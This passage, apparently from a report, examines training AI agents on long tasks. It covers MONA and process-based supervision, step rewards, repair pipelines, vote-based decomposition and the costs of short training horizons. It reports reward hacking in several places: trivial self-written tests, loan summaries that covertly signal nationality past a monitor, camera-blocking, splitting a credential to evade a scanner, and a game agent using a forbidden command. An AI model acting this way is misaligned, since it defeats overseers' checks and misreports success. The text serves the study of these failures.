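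Ought gives two reasons to prefer judging the process over the outcome. Some outcomes, such as the long-term effects of a vaccine, take decades, while a person can judge the next step today. And a system that is never trained on an outcome measure has no incentive to game it. Both reasons apply to the repair that made the online shop reject a second gift-card order. The tests missed the problem, but a programmer who read the repair beforehand might have noticed that it would block legitimate payments.

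Ought also accepts that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had overtaken more structured ones, and nobody knew how to make the structured ones competitive on standard benchmarks.

The blog post *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the idea mainly to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It treats MONA as a newer name for the same idea. In MONA, a Google DeepMind scheme, an overseer rewards each step for its expected usefulness.

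### What MONA changes

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary RL pushes the model towards the action with the highest expected discounted sum of present and later rewards. MONA replaces that sum with

immediate reward + approval

The immediate reward reflects what the environment shows immediately, such as whether a command ran. Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may think months ahead and take advice, but may not look at what the action led to. The sum excludes later rewards, so training gives the agent no reason to arrange them in advance.

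Suppose a model writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests earn up to 0.1 for being valid and correct, and the program earns up to 1 for the share of the tests it passes. The model can write thorough tests, of which its program will pass 60%, or ten copies of one easy test, which its program is sure to pass:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Value of the first step, ordinary RL | Value of the first step, MONA |
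|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ten easy copies | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

If later rewards count in full, easy tests earn the model 0.4 more reward than thorough ones under ordinary RL. Under MONA they earn no more than thorough ones, so training doesn't push the model towards them. The model is still rewarded for the program, but that reward affects only how it writes programs.

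A better overseer might spot the copies and give them only 0.02. MONA would then favour the thorough tests by 0.1 to 0.02, but ordinary RL would still favour the copies by 1.02 to 0.7. Rewarding good steps is therefore not enough if training also credits each step with later rewards.

### MONA's experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings, using identical rewards for both. They designed each setting so that an agent could use a multi-step strategy to earn reward without doing the job properly.

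In the coding setting, which resembled the example above, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then a program for simple Python problems. Its prompt described it as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little to learn. After about 500 training steps under ordinary RL, the model was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary RL scored higher than MONA on the model's own tests but lower on held-out tests of whether the programs worked.

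In the loan setting, the same kind of model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The data was artificial: the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

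MONA scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary RL model scored well above that by covertly signaling applicants' nationalities through the tone of its summaries. For a teacher with $355 a year left after expenses, it wrote of a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, but stressed how little she had to spare when she was English. The monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities, only the ordinary RL model's score fell sharply.

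In the last setting, an agent on a grid of 16 squares was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could double its reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data, the ordinary RL agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended job in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended job in 99.9%.

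In all three settings, MONA came closer than ordinary RL to what the designers wanted. But they chose settings where ordinary RL would exploit a flawed reward, so the results don't show how much performance MONA loses when the reward is accurate. In the grid setting, the approval also came from a policy that already knew the best move at every step, so the agent was almost certain to be competitive. Both language-model settings had only two steps, far fewer than a 500-step software project.

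Farquhar and colleagues also tested two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions. By planning across auctions, the agents could have agreed to take turns winning at very low prices. Agents trained with ordinary RL sometimes tried this but never settled on it, and ended up bidding the same way as agents trained with MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training setup and call the results inconclusive.

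### Plans the overseer wouldn't recognise

MONA's main drawback is that the model can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to see in advance. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who scored each move by how promising it looked would have given it a low score. Ordinary RL could discover moves like this because it learned from the results of games.

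The same thing could happen with the shop's double charges. An agent might find by trial and error that the fault disappears when two servers start in a different order, for reasons that no programmer on the team understands. Ordinary RL would reinforce the change, but an overseer would see no reason to approve it. The agent would then lose the change, whether it was an excellent repair or only hid the fault until the next busy weekend.

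MONA doesn't limit an agent to what its overseer could do alone, though, because it's often easier to recognise a good step than to think of one. Suppose the overseer's approval of an action equals her own chance of finishing the job after it. Her chance is 50% now. It would be 70% if the agent wrote a test that reproduced the double charge, and 40% if it began rewriting the payment code, so MONA trains the agent to write the test. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses this way at every step does at least as well on average as the overseer would have done alone.

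This guarantee assumes that the overseer's estimates are right, and it ensures only one step of improvement on her own way of working. To go further, she would have to predict what the improved agent could achieve from each state. If she estimated that from the agent's results, the reward would again depend on outcomes.

Approval might even train a model faster than outcome reward on some long tasks. When complete successes are very rare, outcome reward gives an agent almost nothing to learn from, but an overseer can tell good steps from bad ones in the first attempt. This advantage could matter more as tasks get longer, but none of MONA's experiments tests it on long tasks where success is very rare.

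Approving each step requires a great many judgements. At one minute per tool call, a person would need 67 hours to score a single 4,000-call attempt, the length of M4's browser project, and over 500 hours to score a group of eight. In practice, another AI model would do most of the scoring, or the developer would score larger steps. Larger steps require fewer judgements but leave more room for cheating within a step, which MONA does nothing to prevent.

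Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary RL, because only ordinary RL optimises for it. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the day, because developers could still detect and correct cheating by those systems. They think MONA becomes worthwhile when ordinary RL leads systems to exploit their reward in ways that developers can't reliably catch.

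That condition looks closer to being met now. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that often cheat, sometimes while reasoning openly about how to fool the grader or about the instructions they are ignoring. But some of this cheating consists of writing the expected test results straight into the code, which a model can do in one step and which was possible in MONA's own coding setting. MONA offers more protection against tricks that are rewarded only in later steps. For example, OpenAI's long-running model split an access credential into disguised pieces to get it past a scanner. An overseer who saw the model do this would have no reason to think it helped with the task.

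A developer can also compromise by counting the rewards of the next few steps and using approval for everything after that. In the grid setting, counting rewards over more steps tended to improve performance but also brought back the camera-blocking. Looking further ahead can also lower performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the better route starts with a less attractive stretch.

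### Where the approval comes from

How much safety MONA provides depends on how the overseer judges each action. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help her carry out her own plan. A more permissive one predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, still without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect the more permissive approach to be the right choice in many cases.

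The overseer could also get the prediction from a better-informed source, such as a research team or a prediction market. This lets her approve a wider range of plans, but the forecasters may not share her aims. In the loan setting, traders might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality, predict a high reward and bid accordingly. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn a high reward.

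Scoring each step by the result after the agent finishes the job would recreate ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues tried a weaker version of this, and it failed. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the result as approval for the summary. The model being trained couldn't coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy's decisions, and nationality again determined who got a loan.

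Heath tried a more realistic overseer in the box-pushing setting. Two simple classifiers estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the chance that it belonged to cheating, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the intended job in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for an agent trained with perfect approval.

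Heath's agent had only 1,536 training steps, against roughly a million in the original experiments, and most configurations ran only once. The short training may be the main reason for both the poor performance and the absence of cheating, since an agent that can barely push one box into a hole isn't likely to manage the more elaborate trick needed to cheat. The classifiers also had to learn what cheating looks like, which requires somebody who can already recognise it, and MONA is most useful where nobody can.

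### Step rewards that bring outcomes back

Developers have another reason to score individual steps: a single reward at the end of a long episode gives little information about any one step. In their survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues call this the central technical problem in training for long tasks. Papers in 2026 proposed many remedies, mostly to improve capability, and many of these remedies don't shorten the credit horizon in MONA's sense.

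The usual way to bring outcomes back into step scores is a learned value estimate. Suppose a developer saves the state of an agent's work on the double charges and lets the agent finish from there eight times. It succeeds six times, so the state's estimated value is 0.75. After the agent's next action, only two of eight continuations succeed, so the new state's value is 0.25 and the action scores −0.5. A second model can learn to predict these values, which avoids running all the continuations. Because the score is a forecast of the final test results, it rewards early steps towards a trick that passes the tests without fixing the problem, even though the training looks myopic because each action is scored immediately. MONA explicitly excludes such scores. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AgentPRM, a method for training a scorer of agents' steps, learns from sampled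 continuations.

Other methods get to the same place by different routes:

- *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives the value of each step from the reward at the end.
- *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention to estimate which earlier steps mattered to its final response, then rewards or penalises them according to how the last step turned out. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, this improved results while cutting the number of interactions by 29.9%.
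- *ABSeeker* (2026) scores each step of a web search using clues that another model recovers by working backwards from the answer. It then adds the discounted scores of all later steps.
- Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, start from a reward for the whole episode and adjust it for each step. They make a smaller adjustment where later events explain most of the difference in results.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, mix the two kinds of reward openly. Their agent plans its work in stages, and a combination of programs and an AI judge checks whether each stage achieved its goal. Leaving aside penalties for certain bad tool calls, a step earns

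outcome + w × stage result

where both results are either 1 or −1, and w is 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one. A step in a good stage of a failed attempt gets −0.8, while a step in a bad stage of a successful attempt gets +0.5, so the outcome dominates.

One exception is the training method of Wang, Friedland and colleagues, which compares each step with steps from the same stage in other attempts at the task. If every attempt fails, the outcome is −1 for all of them and cancels out, so the model learns only from the checks on that stage and its tool calls. When between 0% and 75% of attempts succeed, the method ignores the stage results and uses the outcome alone. It therefore relies on step-level judgement mainly where outcomes provide little information. Their 27-billion-parameter model scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

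They also had to guard against cheating on the step scores. If a stage called for repeated fixing and retesting, an agent could satisfy the judge just by running the same test command several times. MONA's overseer would face the same problem, since each repeated command might look like diligent work.

### Keeping the credit horizon short

Some step scores don't depend on the final result. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) trains a model to score the intermediate steps of software tasks against a rubric. *SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards milestones that the environment reveals as the work proceeds, and discourages agents from breaking something to earn a reward for repairing it. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses a program that can already solve the task to judge each action. These methods are closer to process supervision, but their scores can still apply to more than one step, since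 a reward for a milestone can reinforce fifty earlier actions.

*ViStep-RL* keeps the credit horizon short. Chen, Qin and colleagues trained agents on tasks that require looking at a series of images, using tools and remembering what they found. For example, an agent might read the text in several pictures and later say which one contained a certain word. Each training task comes with a graph of its subgoals and how they depend on each other. After every action, a program checks which subgoals the agent has properly established. The action's reward is the change in the number of established subgoals, minus a penalty for errors, and does not include later progress.

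They compared this with GRPO on the final answer, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model and using the same number of attempts. They also tested each half of the change separately. The table shows the share of 200 tasks that the agent completed with every piece of evidence in order:

| What earns reward | Same credit for the whole episode | Separate credit for each action |
|---|---|---|
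| Final answer | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| Progress on subgoals | 54.0% | 60.0% |

With the same progress reward, an agent credited for each action separately scored 6 points higher than one whose credit was spread over the episode. The gap is only 12 tasks, so much of it may be chance, and the per-action method also differs in updating at most four actions per attempt. Still, the short credit horizon doesn't seem to have hurt performance here. The agent credited per action also gave more correct final answers (67.5%) than an agent trained only on getting the final answer right (58.0%).

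The agent learned to take actions that only help later. Images disappear from its context when it moves on, so it has to save notes before they are useful. When the researchers stopped a smaller version from saving notes, its correct answers fell from 42 out of 200 to none. Training could reward a note immediately because the graph already listed it as a subgoal. The graph served as an error-free equivalent of MONA's overseer.

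These episodes averaged about 15 actions, and the researchers generated the tasks from programs that specified every necessary step. A shop owner whose software charges customers twice can't supply a graph of the steps needed to fix it, because much of the programmer's work is finding out what those steps are.

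## Can long projects be assembled from short tasks?

When somebody knows the steps of a project in advance, the model may not have to handle the whole project. A person or a program can split the work into short tasks, give each one to a model separately, check the results and keep track of the plan. The model then needs training only on short tasks. This has worked on a puzzle of more than a million steps, all of the same known kind. It works less well when each step depends on what the previous one revealed, as in most software projects.

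### A fixed pipeline for software repair

In 2024, many systems for repairing software let the model decide what to do next, and a run could take 30 or 40 turns. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked in *Agentless* whether this was necessary. Their system takes the model through three fixed stages: finding the fault, writing a repair and testing it. The model answers one question at a time and never chooses the next step or operates complex tools.

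For the online shop's double charges, the program would show the model the complaint and a list of the shop's files, without their contents, and ask which look suspicious. The program would also search for code that resembles the complaint and add those files. The model would next see only the names of the functions in these files and pick which to read. Given their full code, it would pick out the lines that need editing and write several possible repairs. It would then write tests meant to reproduce the double charge. The program would run these tests on the old code, keep the best one, and use it with the shop's existing tests to rank the repairs.

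Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at about $0.70 each. That was more bugs than any open-source agent fixed at the time. OpenAI used the pipeline to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

Agents soon overtook pipelines on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8% in a pipeline that wrote 40 repairs per bug and 49.0% as an agent with a single attempt. By September 2025, the best pipeline score in the paper was 60.4%, while Claude 4 Sonnet reached 72.7% and GPT-5 reached 74.9% as agents. The agents used stronger models, so the gap doesn't measure how much using a pipeline lowers the score.

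However, *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that a model in a fixed pipeline can't revise its diagnosis when the repairs fail their tests. If the model picks the payment code in the first stage but the fault is in the checkout page, every repair will be in the wrong place.

According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), the standard design is now a model that reads a terminal and issues commands. The paper's system still runs such agents within fixed phases, and it checks each run's repair against tests written in other runs.

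### Training on the stages

A pipeline stage is also a convenient training task because it is short and a program can check the result. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, focuses its RL for software on the repair stage. Yang and colleagues used this kind of training to prepare a model for work as an agent.

"Kimi-Dev: Agentless Training as Skill Prior for SWE-Agents" continued the pretraining of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen base model on about 150 billion tokens, including bug reports and the code changes that resolved them. It then fine-tuned the model on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 and used RL to train it to fix bugs and write tests. In the RL tasks, the model received the relevant files, reasoned at length and gave one answer, which earned a reward of 1 or 0 depending on the test results. The files and the model's output together were limited to 64,000 tokens. A developer could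 have run all of this RL without giving the model tools, as long as it allowed chains of thought of that length.

The finished model, Kimi-Dev, scored 60.4% in the pipeline by choosing among 40 repairs with the help of 40 tests. With one repair and one test, it scored 48.0%. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,016 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent, its own score as an agent was almost the same, 48.6%, without any RL on multi-turn tasks.

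The earlier training clearly helped. When the original base model was trained to imitate the same records, it succeeded in about 39% of attempts, compared with 48% for Kimi-Dev. Kimi-Dev matched the base model's best score with about a fiftieth as much agent data. It also kept benefiting from extra turns beyond 70, while the base model's gains tailed off at around 50.

This is better evidence for transfer from short tasks than most of the puzzle experiments, because the model is larger and the bugs are real. But the extended pretraining included synthetic examples of agents at work. After each version was trained to imitate about 200 records, the one from before the fine-tuning and RL was roughly as good as the later ones, so much of the head start may have come from pretraining data. Kimi-Dev also scored well below its teacher's 62.3%.

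### A million steps by vote

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divides a task as finely as possible. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will make its first mistake after about a thousand moves.

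The MAKER system uses a fresh call to the model for each move. The call contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. It then passes the winning move and position to the next call, which contains none of the earlier moves.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and, in the worst case, all its wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

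pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Wrong results per step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of 4 takes about 4.1 answers per step on average, so roughly four times the computation turns certain failure into near-certain success. Longer tasks need only slightly more voting. A lead of 5 would give a 90% chance of getting through a billion steps. But voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong in the same way. If p is 40%, a lead of 3 selects the right answer only 23% of the time.

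Meyerson and colleagues ran the puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and required a lead of 3. They discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs of faulty reasoning. The system made every move correctly.

The formula assumes that the model's errors on a given step are independent, which wasn't quite true. One step took 18 rounds of voting. Before the researchers discarded the suspicious answers, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Some positions evidently produce repeated errors, and voting can't correct a mistake that keeps getting the most votes.

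MAKER shows that a model can carry out a very long plan without being able to keep track of it. But the researchers supplied the plan, putting the strategy in every call to the model and deciding what counted as a step, because they wanted to separate following a plan from making one.

### When answers are hard to compare

Voting among repeated attempts requires a way to tell whether two answers match. This is easy in the Towers of Hanoi, where two moves are either identical or different. It is harder in software, where two good fixes for a double-charging bug might not share a line of code and so wouldn't count as votes for the same answer. *DIANOIA* (2026) found that voting among five answers added only 2 percentage points on a set of short programming problems. On the 2025 AIME contest, where answers are easy to compare, voting lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 56.7%, because most of the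 answers to many of the harder problems were wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that if any one wrong answer is likelier than the right one, adding votes makes failure increasingly certain.

Larger steps have the same problem even in the puzzle, because whole sequences of moves have to match. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with a 99% success rate per move and the same required lead, giving each call 100 moves would multiply the total cost by about 2.7, and giving it 1,000 moves would multiply it by about 23,000.

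Tests can replace exact matching as a way to choose among answers. Kimi-Dev did better when it wrote three repairs and chose among them with three tests it had also written than when it took a majority vote among 40 repairs. But for a new payment system, someone has to decide what each part should do before anyone can test it. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to automate this step with models that propose ways to split a task and vote on the proposals. Their early results are on multiplying large numbers, which is much easier to divide into parts than building a payment system.

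### What scaffolds add to current models

Newer scaffolds let the model divide up the work. In Prime Agent, which Prime Intellect released in August 2026, the model's only tool is a Python session that stays open throughout the job. The model can store material there instead of in its context window, write programs to search its own history, and start copies of itself to work on parts of the task. It can also save notes and useful procedures for later.

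*Prime Agent*, a launch post by Karten, Zhang and Thomas, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. The model's baseline is 30%. NVIDIA reports 100% with the same model in a different scaffold, AVO. Both gains are large, and neither involved changing the model's parameters.

The difference may not be entirely due to the scaffold. In the accompanying paper, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the 30% from published results because their own runs with ordinary scaffolds scored lower, and they say the comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. In direct comparisons on other tasks, Opus 5's scores in Prime Agent and in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, were mostly within a few points of each other, though on a test of long reasoning it scored 72.2% in Prime Agent and 55.8% in Claude Code. In multi-day attempts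 to speed up the training of a small language model, the choice of scaffold made little difference to the final records.

These results also don't show how much a scaffold could help a model trained only on short tasks. Opus 5 and the other models tested have presumably had a great deal of agentic training, which would help them use tools, decide what to write down and recover from errors. A fair test would use the same scaffold with two versions of one model, one trained on long episodes and the other only on short ones, but Karten and colleagues don't report one. They think current models leave many of Prime Agent's features unused because they weren't trained to use them, and they expect training models and scaffolds together to become the main route to new long-horizon abilities. A restricted developer could train a model to use each feature in short tasks, but couldn't reward it for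 using the features well over a whole project.

A scaffold with a memory can also bring back some of the risks that training on short tasks was meant to avoid. In one run of the factory-building game Factorio, an agent found a command that put resources straight into its machines. It used the command despite regular reminders not to cheat, then saved the trick as a reusable skill. No training was involved, so a cap on the length of training episodes would not have prevented this.

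### What gets lost between tasks

When a job is divided, no single call to the model includes all the information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving both the same tools and overall computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%, since different agents could study different sources at once. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, the team with a coordinator scored 28.2% and the single agent 56.8%. All four kinds of team were also slightly worse than a single agent at fixing software bugs, though that test used only 20 bugs.

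The Minecraft failures show how dividing a task among agents can create extra work. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. The agents used much of their budget on messages to each other.

Agents also leave things out of their messages. An agent that has read the shop's payment logs may know that the bank repeats a request after 30 seconds, but not mention this because it seems irrelevant to the agent's own task. The next agent writes a repair that ignores repeats only within 10 seconds, so the shop continues to charge people twice.

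Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, varied how finely a system divided the same five decisions about sales tax. Accuracy was 72% when one worker made all five decisions, 83% with either of two intermediate divisions, and 77% with a separate worker for each decision. The test used only 40 invented cases, so the higher accuracy of the intermediate divisions could be chance. When Santos inserted a false but plausible record into the process, every version did worse. The finely divided ones declined most, probably because a worker with a narrow task has less information that could reveal the mistake.

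Keeping a job in one long run also has drawbacks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 3,100 agent runs and found that planning and memory errors become dominant as tasks get longer. One agent, for example, deleted a database backup before it had finished copying the data. A system that keeps the plan outside the model could prevent that kind of mistake, provided the plan lists the steps in the right order.

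### People as the holders of the plan

A person can change the plan when the work turns up something unexpected, which a fixed pipeline can't do. Usage data Anthropic published in January 2026 suggest this may help a great deal. METR's tests put the 50% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 2 hours. In Anthropic's data, the model succeeded half the time at tasks of about 3.5 hours when customers' software called it directly. In the Claude.ai app, where people can split up a job and correct the model as it goes, it succeeded half the time at tasks of about 19 hours.

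People choose what to bring to the app and may avoid jobs they expect it to fail, so this result doesn't mean that human direction makes tasks five times longer feasible. Testing that would require randomly assigning the same projects to people who direct each step and people who delegate everything, then counting both successes and human hours.

METR (2026) found that experienced programmers took about 20% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, but it considers the data from its newer experiment unreliable, partly because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR designed neither experiment to compare directing an agent step by step with delegating the whole task. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a smaller observational study of 19 developers, some of whom handed over whole tasks while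 others worked through subtasks with the agent. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked unwritten knowledge. A person who keeps control of the plan can supply some of it, but has to notice that the agent needs it.

A model that can be trusted only with very short tasks saves much less labour than one trusted with longer tasks, however cheap it is to run, because a person has to describe each task and check the result. Suppose a project would take a skilled person 500 hours. If she divides it into 1,000 half-hour tasks and spends ten minutes describing and checking each one, she will spend 167 hours on the project, even if the model never fails. With four-hour tasks that take her 20 minutes each, she will spend 42 hours.

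Better software can help one person supervise more agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for overseeing several coding agents at once. People using it ran 3.25 agents in parallel, about one more than without it, and finished 5.7 small jobs instead of 4.2, in slightly less time. But in *Kolab* (2026), a collection of recordings of professionals working with agents on long problems, satisfaction with the collaboration was lower when more human and agent activity happened at the same time.

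People still seem to make the larger decisions for now. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports on AI research in which 96.5% of tasks involved AI. Researchers mostly delegated running experiments, fixing failures and reporting progress, and less often delegated the choice of what to study. This is compatible with people planning and models executing, although a delegated experiment can itself be a long task.

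But people aren't always the better planners. *Human Tool* (2026) tested the reverse arrangement, in which the AI divided up the work, tracked progress and called on people only for particular judgements. Results improved on both a planning task and a creative one, where average quality scores from an AI grader rose from 58.6 to 68.4. Participants had less to coordinate and could spend more time on important decisions. To get the same benefit on a six-month project, a developer would need a model that could maintain a six-month plan, even though splitting up the work was supposed to make that ability unnecessary.

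## Could a developer that restricted training horizons stay competitive?

Long-horizon training takes a great deal of computing power to produce each reward. A developer that kept to short episodes could use that power for more attempts or a larger base model, which could help make up for any ability it lost by limiting episode length.

### How much a model can learn from one reward

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who doubts the shape of OpenAI's loss curve, put figures on this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. When a checker reports only a pass or a fail, the model can learn at most one bit from the episode, as much as somebody learns from seeing how a fair coin landed. It learns less if the result was easy to predict:

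information in bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If an agent generates a million tokens before it gets a result that provides one bit of information, it learns a millionth of a bit per token, a thousand times less than in an episode of 1,000 tokens. Ord thinks a million tokens is about right for tasks at the edge of a model's ability. METR let o3 use some 16 million tokens per task, including what it read, and he guesses that a million of those were output. He estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token even in its later stages, because every token in the data can correct the model's prediction.

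The formula gives these upper limits:

| Episode length | Chance of success | Bits per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 50% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 99% | 81 |
| 1,000 tokens | 99.99% | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 50% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 10% | 0.5 |

Ord notes that short training tasks lose some of their advantage over long ones when the model is already good at them. They still keep an advantage until the model succeeds about 99.99% of the time. A developer that trained only on short tasks would get far more feedback for its money than one that trained on long tasks.

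Short training episodes would give feedback about different things than long ones. Even a million short episodes of fixing single faults might contain no information about which repairs to an online shop will block a gift-card order three weeks later.

There are also good reasons to think a model can learn more than one bit from a long episode. A checker can give partial scores. A count of how many of 50 tests passed has 51 possible values, so it could carry up to 5.7 bits. Ord accepts this but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine-grained score. A critic, the second model that forecasts success partway through an attempt, can provide a signal after every tool call. It has to learn its forecasts from the same scarce results, but it usually starts out as a language model, so pretraining may already have taught it that deleting a backup is a bad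 sign.

Bits also differ in value. Learning whether a repair worked is nearly always useful, while much of what a model learns in pretraining is as trivial as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board (Ord's own example). How developers allocate compute suggests that they find the bits from RL valuable. MiniMax used a fifth as much compute for M4's RL as for its pretraining, which would make little sense if all bits were worth the same. Results so far support that judgment. Epoch AI points to the 2024 acceleration in its own index and to a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October of that year, as reasoning models spread.

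Ord reconciles this success with his argument by suggesting that RL teaches narrow skills in great depth. Google DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made an agent worse at learning another. If Ord is right, a developer that restricted training horizons would fall behind mainly in the kinds of work its rivals train on with long episodes.

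A developer that restricted training horizons might also make up some of the difference by letting its models work longer. Using OpenAI's benchmark data, Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it takes 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. At that rate, a developer that did a hundredth of its rival's RL could catch up by using ten times as much compute on each task. This is an extrapolation, and it assumes that the restricted model can make good use of the extra time. It would also be uneconomical for a popular product, because the developer would pay for the extra compute on every task, while its rival pays for the extra training only once.

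Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. A developer with a tenfold cost disadvantage might therefore pay only a few cents more on easy jobs, but on the hardest ones its rival's costs would be falling too.

### What the developer would keep and lose

Suppose the developer caps chains of thought at 50,000 tokens and tool-using episodes at 30 calls, and bases rewards only on what happens within an episode. Nobody has published a test of these limits on a frontier model, so the judgements below about frontier models are inferences from small models and from what unrestricted models can and can't do.

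The developer would probably keep nearly all of its ability to solve math contest problems, since QED-Nano came close to much larger models after training on responses of that length. Any estimate for research mathematics is closer to a guess, because nobody outside the leading companies knows how much training on long tasks contributed to the proofs of 2026.

A cap on training horizons would probably hurt question answering least. Most questions take one reply, and the knowledge needed for it comes largely from pretraining, which the cap doesn't affect. Performance on questions that need dozens of searches would drop more, but perhaps not by much. In *Long-MDR*, agents that could take 75 turns from the start of training did no better than agents limited to 25.

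Restricting training horizons would probably hurt some computer-use agents more than others. In AppWorld's simulated email and shopping tasks, any limit from 30 to 60 turns gave much the same results, so an agent that books a trip or files an expense claim should lose little. An agent that manages somebody's inbox for months has to work among its own old messages and unfinished tasks, as in the *No Reset* sessions. It could lose a lot, but the evidence for this is weak.

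The losses would matter most in software engineering. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that public models' time horizons reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers and were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer whose cap halved its model's time horizon would be less than four months behind. If the cap cut the horizon to a tenth, or 2.7 hours, the developer would be about a year behind. Published experiments can't show which estimate is closer. SWE-1.7's gains, for example, came from several changes, and longer tasks were only one of them.

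OpenAI's figures for its own staff suggest that the loss would vary a lot within software. In its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without help, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the work on inference code, which runs finished models for users.

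If those tasks were of similar length, length explains little of the gap. The gap may exist because watching a training run consists of many similar checks, while the decisions in a piece of inference code affect each other. A restricted developer could teach the checks in short episodes, but it would probably have more trouble with the inference code, which is also where unrestricted training has the most room for improvement.

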